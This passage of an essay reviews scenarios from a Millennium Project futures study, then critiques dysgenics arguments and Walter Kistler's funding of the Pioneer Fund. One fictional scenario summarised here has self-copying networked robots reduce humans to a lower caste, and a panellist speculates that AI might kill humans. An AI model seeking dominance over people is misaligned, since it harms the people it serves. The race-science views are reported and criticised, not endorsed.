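"Still Alive at 3000", also by Glenn, is the most hopeful. Ten billion people live on Earth and 50 billion in space, though humanity has first been through cyber and biological wars, new diseases and a series of earthquakes that destroyed several megacities. The earthquakes cause a wave of compassion that speeds up agreement on global ethics, so the factor that the panel ranked 16th has a large part in the story. Parents take their children abroad for genetic enhancement of intelligence. Other countries then legalise it, but require clinics to check genes that influence compassion as well. Religious and ecological groups eventually drop their objections, but this proves premature because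 the changes introduce new diseases and weaknesses that later generations inherit. By 3000 people die only by accident or choice, and neither privacy nor poverty in the old sense exists.

Panellists disagreed about whether this was good news. One called it "overly optimistic" and another "unrealistically pessimistic". A third asked how the cost of space launches could have fallen during such disasters. Another thought that immortality without God would be hell. That remark seems to have inspired one of the big questions listed in the study, which a typing error turned into "Would immorality in a godless world be hell?"

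Gordon's "The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire" covers the possibility that the list of factors omitted. In the twenty-first century people love their robots, which do dull and dangerous jobs. The robots learn to copy themselves and begin to evolve. In 2235 most of them join a common network, through which they share everything they know. They become teachers, artists, politicians and explorers, while humans sink to a lower caste that the robots tolerate and rather pity. Around 2500 people start to rebel. "Cyber commandos" study the robots' mechanical and emotional weaknesses and, over three generations, carry out a plan that ends the robots' ability to reproduce. By 3000 humans again control the few remaining robots, but almost everyone is a cyborg, and only religious fanatics remain unaltered.

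The plot depends on people outwitting machines that think better than they do. A panellist who read the draft asked whether such robots would be fooled. Gordon wrote the question into the final version and answered that the commandos used "human ingenuity, randomness, secrecy, dedication, and distraction". That answer doesn't explain how the commandos kept a plan secret for three generations from machines that shared everything they learned. Another panellist objected to an earlier step in the story, unable to see why the robots' owners would ever allow unplanned changes or give up control over which designs got copied.

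### The panel's response

The second round changed the scenarios. When Gordon's draft mentioned museums that recorded the folly of human civilisation, a panellist asked, "What about the glory?", and the final version mentions both. In Glenn's draft of the extinction scenario, humanity evolved into a system of robots and computers. One panellist thought it more likely that networked computers would see humans as a threat, and warned that "we will not know what hit us". In the final version, the artificial life forms may have killed the last humans "before they knew what hit them".

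Glenn and Gordon did less to address the most common complaint, that new technology drove nearly every story while culture, religion and social change reacted to it. One panellist asked whether women had written any of the scenarios and whether all the authors were American. Another found too much "technobabble". The choice of subjects supports the critics. Time travel was not among the 19 factors, and extraterrestrial contact ranked 17th, yet each got a scenario. Human-environment dynamics ranked first but did not get its own. A panellist pointed out that none of the six scenarios had dealt thoroughly with humanity's relationship with nature, though this seemed to be the key to the future.

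Five panellists offered their own scenarios. Rosaleen Love imagined robots working out their own ethics and demonstrating at trade talks in 2050, and Jeffrey McNeely described a golden age of biological industry and self-reliant local communities. Forrest Bishop's history began with a currency collapse that led to the end of hierarchical government. Allen Tough, who had organised the Hawaii workshop, wrote about an alien probe that reveals its knowledge one subject a year.

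Gerald Nordley's "Boring Progress as Usual" has the clearest reasoning. Nordley argued that a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears physical limits. Travel has sped up from walking pace to orbital rockets, for example, but it cannot exceed the speed of light. By 3000 most technologies now expected will have levelled off, so the most eventful period should be the next century. His argument applies only to technologies that people can already foresee, but he explains the timing, which Glenn and Gordon rarely do.

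The inventor Ray Kurzweil also thought that the Millennium Project's scenarios spread the changes over too many centuries. In a note introducing a 2002 reprint, he argued that technological progress accelerates, so the developments would arrive much earlier. He was right about at least one of them, since robots now routinely share networks, which the story placed in 2235. A panellist had already told Gordon that this date was far too late.

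## The dispute over heredity, intelligence and population

Population was part of the survey's top-ranked factor, and it caused one of the sharpest arguments at the meetings. Some participants worried about how many people there would be, and others about which people were having the most children. The second worry led to questions about heredity, intelligence and race. Walter Kistler, who funded the meetings, shared that worry and also funded people who studied it.

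### Overpopulation and dysgenics

Inayatullah names three people on one side of the debate: the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who wrote *The g Factor*, a book on general intelligence; the psychologist and neuroscientist Glayde Whitney; and the author Michael Hart. They saw overpopulation and illegal immigration into rich countries as among the biggest obstacles facing humanity. Inayatullah calls this the majority view but gives no count. Without naming them, he writes that "many" believed the poor have too many children while the intelligent and wealthy have too few. They thought this would damage the human genome over the long term and that "the stupid will rule the world".

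That wording is his, as he quotes none of the three men directly, and he was on the other side of the dispute. He says that opponents saw the argument as "foundationally evil". It is also unclear how many of those who worried about population growth believed in genetic decline. The environmentalists Crispin Tickell and Ed Ayres, for example, made no reference to intelligence when they argued that population growth in poor countries and greedy consumption in rich ones were both damaging ecosystems.

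The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a US civil rights organisation that tracks extremist groups, quoted Kistler in its 2008 report *Walter P. Kistler Becomes Sole Donor to the Racist Pioneer Fund*. He wrote that people with "negative social behaviors and lower intelligence" were having more children than college graduates. He feared that the genes behind success were becoming rarer in the American population, and that this could lead to the "decay of our civilization and culture".

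In a statement that Lima reposted in *Welcome to the future!*, the foundation made a milder and more general case when it explained why it had created its Kistler Prize. It argued that technology and political ideologies had affected reproduction, and so "the rules of Darwinian selection are being changed". It said that leaders busy with short-term problems were ignoring this, and it wanted unbiased research into how genes and society affect each other.

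### Replies from Sardar, Lim and Judge

Ziauddin Sardar thought that population growth was a symptom of deeper problems, which Inayatullah summarizes as inequality and fear of the future. On this view, where men dominate women, or a colonial power or ethnic group controls the wealth, other people are the only resource a person has. The counterexample was the Indian state of Kerala, which had achieved low population growth, partly because it had strong social security and women controlled their own bodies and futures. Inayatullah doesn't say who raised this example.

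Kerala is a good counterexample to the claim that poor places are bound to have fast-growing populations. It does not address the dysgenic argument, which depends on who has children rather than how many are born. A country's birth rate can fall by half while the differences in birth rate between groups stay the same.

In the discussion of enhancing intelligence, Meng Kin Lim made a more relevant point when he demanded social equality first. When children grow up with unequal schooling and health care, a gap in their test scores doesn't show a gap in their genes. Inayatullah went further and wrote that IQ tests measure only the ability to take IQ tests. That is too strong, since the scores also help predict how people do at school and work, but he was right that there is no single gene for intelligence.

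Judge doubted that high intelligence would solve much, though he did not object to the foundation's interest in it. In his critique for Laetus in Praesens, he wrote that members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, are not known for managing complicated situations. He added that very intelligent people may also be good at hiding their blind spots, even from themselves. He believed that leaders needed "integrative intelligence", which draws on the insights of specialists and which a single scale could not measure.

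He applied the same reasoning to arguments about black and white IQ. Even if white people did score higher, he wrote, future generations might weigh this against slavery, colonialism, world wars and the nuclear arms race, and judge them collectively stupid. He suggested that the foundation add collective intelligence to its programme on the evolution of human intelligence.

Judge gives examples rather than evidence, and Mensa was never set up to run anything. But he found a gap in Kistler's argument. Kistler infers the decay of civilisation directly from lower average intelligence, even though highly educated societies started both world wars.

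### Testing the dysgenic claim

Dysgenics would threaten humanity only if people with lower ability had more children than others and those children inherited genes that reduce ability. The effect would also have to outweigh any gains from better schooling and health, and continue for centuries.

The link between ability and family size varies by country and sex. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, studied 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981, most of whom had taken a test for military service. Men with higher scores became fathers later but had more children, mainly because many of the lowest-scoring men had none. If every child had inherited the father's score, the average would have risen by about half an IQ point in a generation. The pattern held as the welfare state grew, although some supporters of the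 dysgenic claim blame welfare for higher birth rates among the less able.

But women rarely took the test, and other studies find that women with higher scores tend to have fewer children. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) lists research from the Nordic countries and the United States in which education and family size are linked in opposite directions for men and women. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also cite a 2018 review that found a negative link between ability and number of children in modern Western societies that strengthened over the twentieth century. So Kistler's premise about who has more children had some support, though not everywhere.

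Genetic data give a more direct test. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) used polygenic scores, which add up the tiny statistical effects of about 1.3 million genetic variants. Among 409,629 British people, scores that predicted more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children, and the pattern was similar in their parents' generation. The effects were small, and strongest among people with low incomes and little education. They were reversed among mothers who had their first child at 22 or later.

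Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui offer an economic explanation. Higher wages make children easier to afford, but they also increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising them. The second effect is stronger at low incomes, and the two roughly balance at higher ones. If this is right, reducing poverty would probably weaken the selection, which gives Sardar and Lim a better reply to dysgenics than Kerala does. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui conclude that it is probably too early to tell whether such selection matters much for population averages.

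A polygenic score for education also does not measure inborn intelligence. *Raising the Floor?* (2025), a Swedish study, found that the score predicted education nearly twice as strongly among people from different families as among siblings, so much of its predictive power probably reflects family background. The score's link with education more than doubled between people born in the 1920s and the 1980s, so the effect of the same genes depends partly on the society. Education levels in Britain rose even while selection ran slightly against the genes linked to education. According to *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* (2026), 9% of a group born in 1946 obtained university degrees, compared with 31% of a group born in 1970.

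Test scores have changed much faster than genes could. An Icelandic study that Bratsberg and Rogeberg cite implies a genetic decline of about 0.3 IQ points per decade. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (2021) reports that measured scores rose by about three points per decade over the past century. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s.

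More recently, scores have fallen in several countries. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) describes competing explanations. Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn suggested dysgenic fertility as a possible cause in Finland. Researchers in Norway pointed to digital calculators, outdated vocabulary questions and changes in what the tests measure. In an earlier paper, Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared Norwegian brothers and found the same rise and fall within families, so a change in which parents were having children could not explain it. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) warns that higher scores don't mean younger generations are smarter in practice. By the same reasoning, the recent decline doesn't prove that younger generations are less smart in practice.

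The claim looks much more alarming over a thousand years. A loss of 0.3 points per decade is hard to notice in a lifetime, but over a millennium it adds up to 30 points, which would bring an average person close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. This calculation assumes that more than thirty generations will keep having children in the pattern of the twentieth century. That pattern already varies between men and women and between younger and older mothers, and parents may be able to choose their children's genes long before the year 3000. Molitor's projection of body weight has the same flaw as this calculation.

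None of these studies supports the fear about the world's racial make-up. The British study covered only white people and the Norwegian one only men born in Norway, so neither compares races or countries. Lynn did compare nations, ranking them by IQ. HOPE not hate, a British group that campaigns against the far right, says in its *History of the Pioneer Fund* (2024) that he ignored higher African test results and based his figure for Congo on 88 children.

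### Kistler and the Pioneer Fund

The Pioneer Fund is an American foundation that has paid for research on race, intelligence and eugenics. Wickliffe Draper, a textile magnate, started it in 1937 to pursue "race betterment". According to the SPLC's profile *Pioneer Fund*, this meant promoting the genetic stock of people descended mainly from white settlers of the original thirteen states. HOPE not hate reports that the fund's first act was to distribute a Nazi film that helped prepare Germans for the killing of disabled people. The fund later gave Jensen more than $1 million over three decades, and also funded anti-immigration groups. The SPLC lists it as a hate group. On its website, the fund called its researchers "race-realists", who see race as a natural phenomenon to study.

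The SPLC reported in 2008 that Kistler had given the fund $200,000 since 2003 and had become its only donor. His gifts were the first substantial support it had received since the Canadian psychologist J. Philippe Rushton became its president in 2002. From 2002 to 2006 the fund gave about $588,000 for the work of Rushton and Lynn, a member of its board. Kistler's donations equaled about a third of that amount.

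SPLC also found links to the foundation. In 2001 the foundation gave Lynn a $15,000 grant for a study called "Is Fertility for Intelligence in the United States Dysgenic?" A 2004 paper by Lynn and Marian Van Court, *New evidence of dysgenic fertility for intelligence in the United States*, may be the result.

The report names three people it calls "race scientists" who had taken part in foundation events:

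- Whitney had written an admiring introduction to the 1998 autobiography of David Duke, a former Klansman.
- Hart described himself as a "white separatist".
- Michael Levin, a philosopher at the City University of New York, believed that white people were genetically superior to black people.

Inayatullah's essay supports the SPLC's account of Whitney and Hart but doesn't mention Levin. The SPLC also wrote that most of the foundation's work was unrelated to race science, and that the foundation mainly held seminars on subjects such as climate change and energy security.

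Kistler told the SPLC that he was "fearless" about supporting research into human differences and would be happy to give more. He dismissed criticism of the Pioneer Fund as applying only to its "history and past". He said that he had never personally discriminated against anybody and that his closest colleagues were "a Jew, an East Indian, and a woman".

The defence based on history fails because between 2002 and 2006 one of the fund's main beneficiaries was *American Renaissance*, a newsletter whose publisher, Jared Taylor, had argued in its pages that black people cannot sustain any kind of civilisation. Unlike an ordinary funder of science, the fund had no peer review and didn't require proof that researchers had done the work it paid for.

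Citron called the foundation "anti-racist" and said that Kistler had only one vote on its board and that the board did not let his personal views influence it. He did not think Kistler, his friend, was a racist, but said Kistler had a "distorted view of race" and should "know better than to try to support hate groups". He also said that Kistler had brought race scientists to the foundation over the years and had included Whitney in some of its programmes. Kistler denied inviting Whitney.

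Citron's defence is partly convincing. A foundation that served only Kistler's views would hardly have invited Sardar, or let Judge lecture it on white stupidity. But the foundation's grant to Lynn paid for research on the question that worried Kistler most, so his views had some influence.

The fund declined after Rushton died in 2012. SPLC's *Pioneer Fund Assets Divided, New Leadership Appointed* (2013) reports that he had moved half its assets to his own institute that August, and Lynn then took over the fund. HOPE not hate's *Polygenic Scores* describes how a company now called Polygenic Scores has continued the fund's work.

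### The Kistler Prize

From 2000 to 2011 the foundation awarded $100,000 a year for work on the connections between the human genome and human society. The winners had little in common beyond an interest in heredity or evolution. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, who won in 2002, used genes to trace ancient migrations and argued that dividing humanity into races had no sound biological basis. Jensen won in 2003. Svante Pääbo, who recovered DNA from Neanderthals, won in 2009, and Leroy Hood won in 2010. Nanowerk (2010) reported that the foundation's Sesh Velamoor praised Hood for helping people with serious illnesses.

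Jensen's award was the most controversial at the time of the SPLC's report. In 1969 he had attacked Head Start, an early education programme for poor children, and argued that social programmes could not raise the average IQ of black children. Kistler called him one of the most respected scientists in his field. The SPLC replied that most other experts disagreed, but Jensen's standing among intelligence researchers was higher than that suggests. The International Society for Intelligence Research gave him its lifetime achievement award, as its *2006 Arthur Jensen* records. James Flynn, who disputed some of his conclusions, wrote after his death that he had left a void. But researchers could respect Jensen's work on measuring intelligence without agreeing with his views on race.

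Citron gave two reasons for the award. The first, that Jensen had devised the "g factor", a measure of general intelligence, is wrong, because Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904. The second was that the prize's advisers considered how much courage a scientist had shown against hostile colleagues. Kistler applied the same standard to the geneticist Craig Venter, praising his "courage and conviction despite criticism and opposition" in the Bellevue Reporter in 2008. It is a poor standard for judging science, because researchers face opposition when their evidence is weak as well as when they are ahead of their time.

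By 2008 Jensen sat on the prize's advisory panel. The last winner, in 2011, was Charles Murray. He co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a widely criticised 1994 book on intelligence that cited several researchers the Pioneer Fund had supported.
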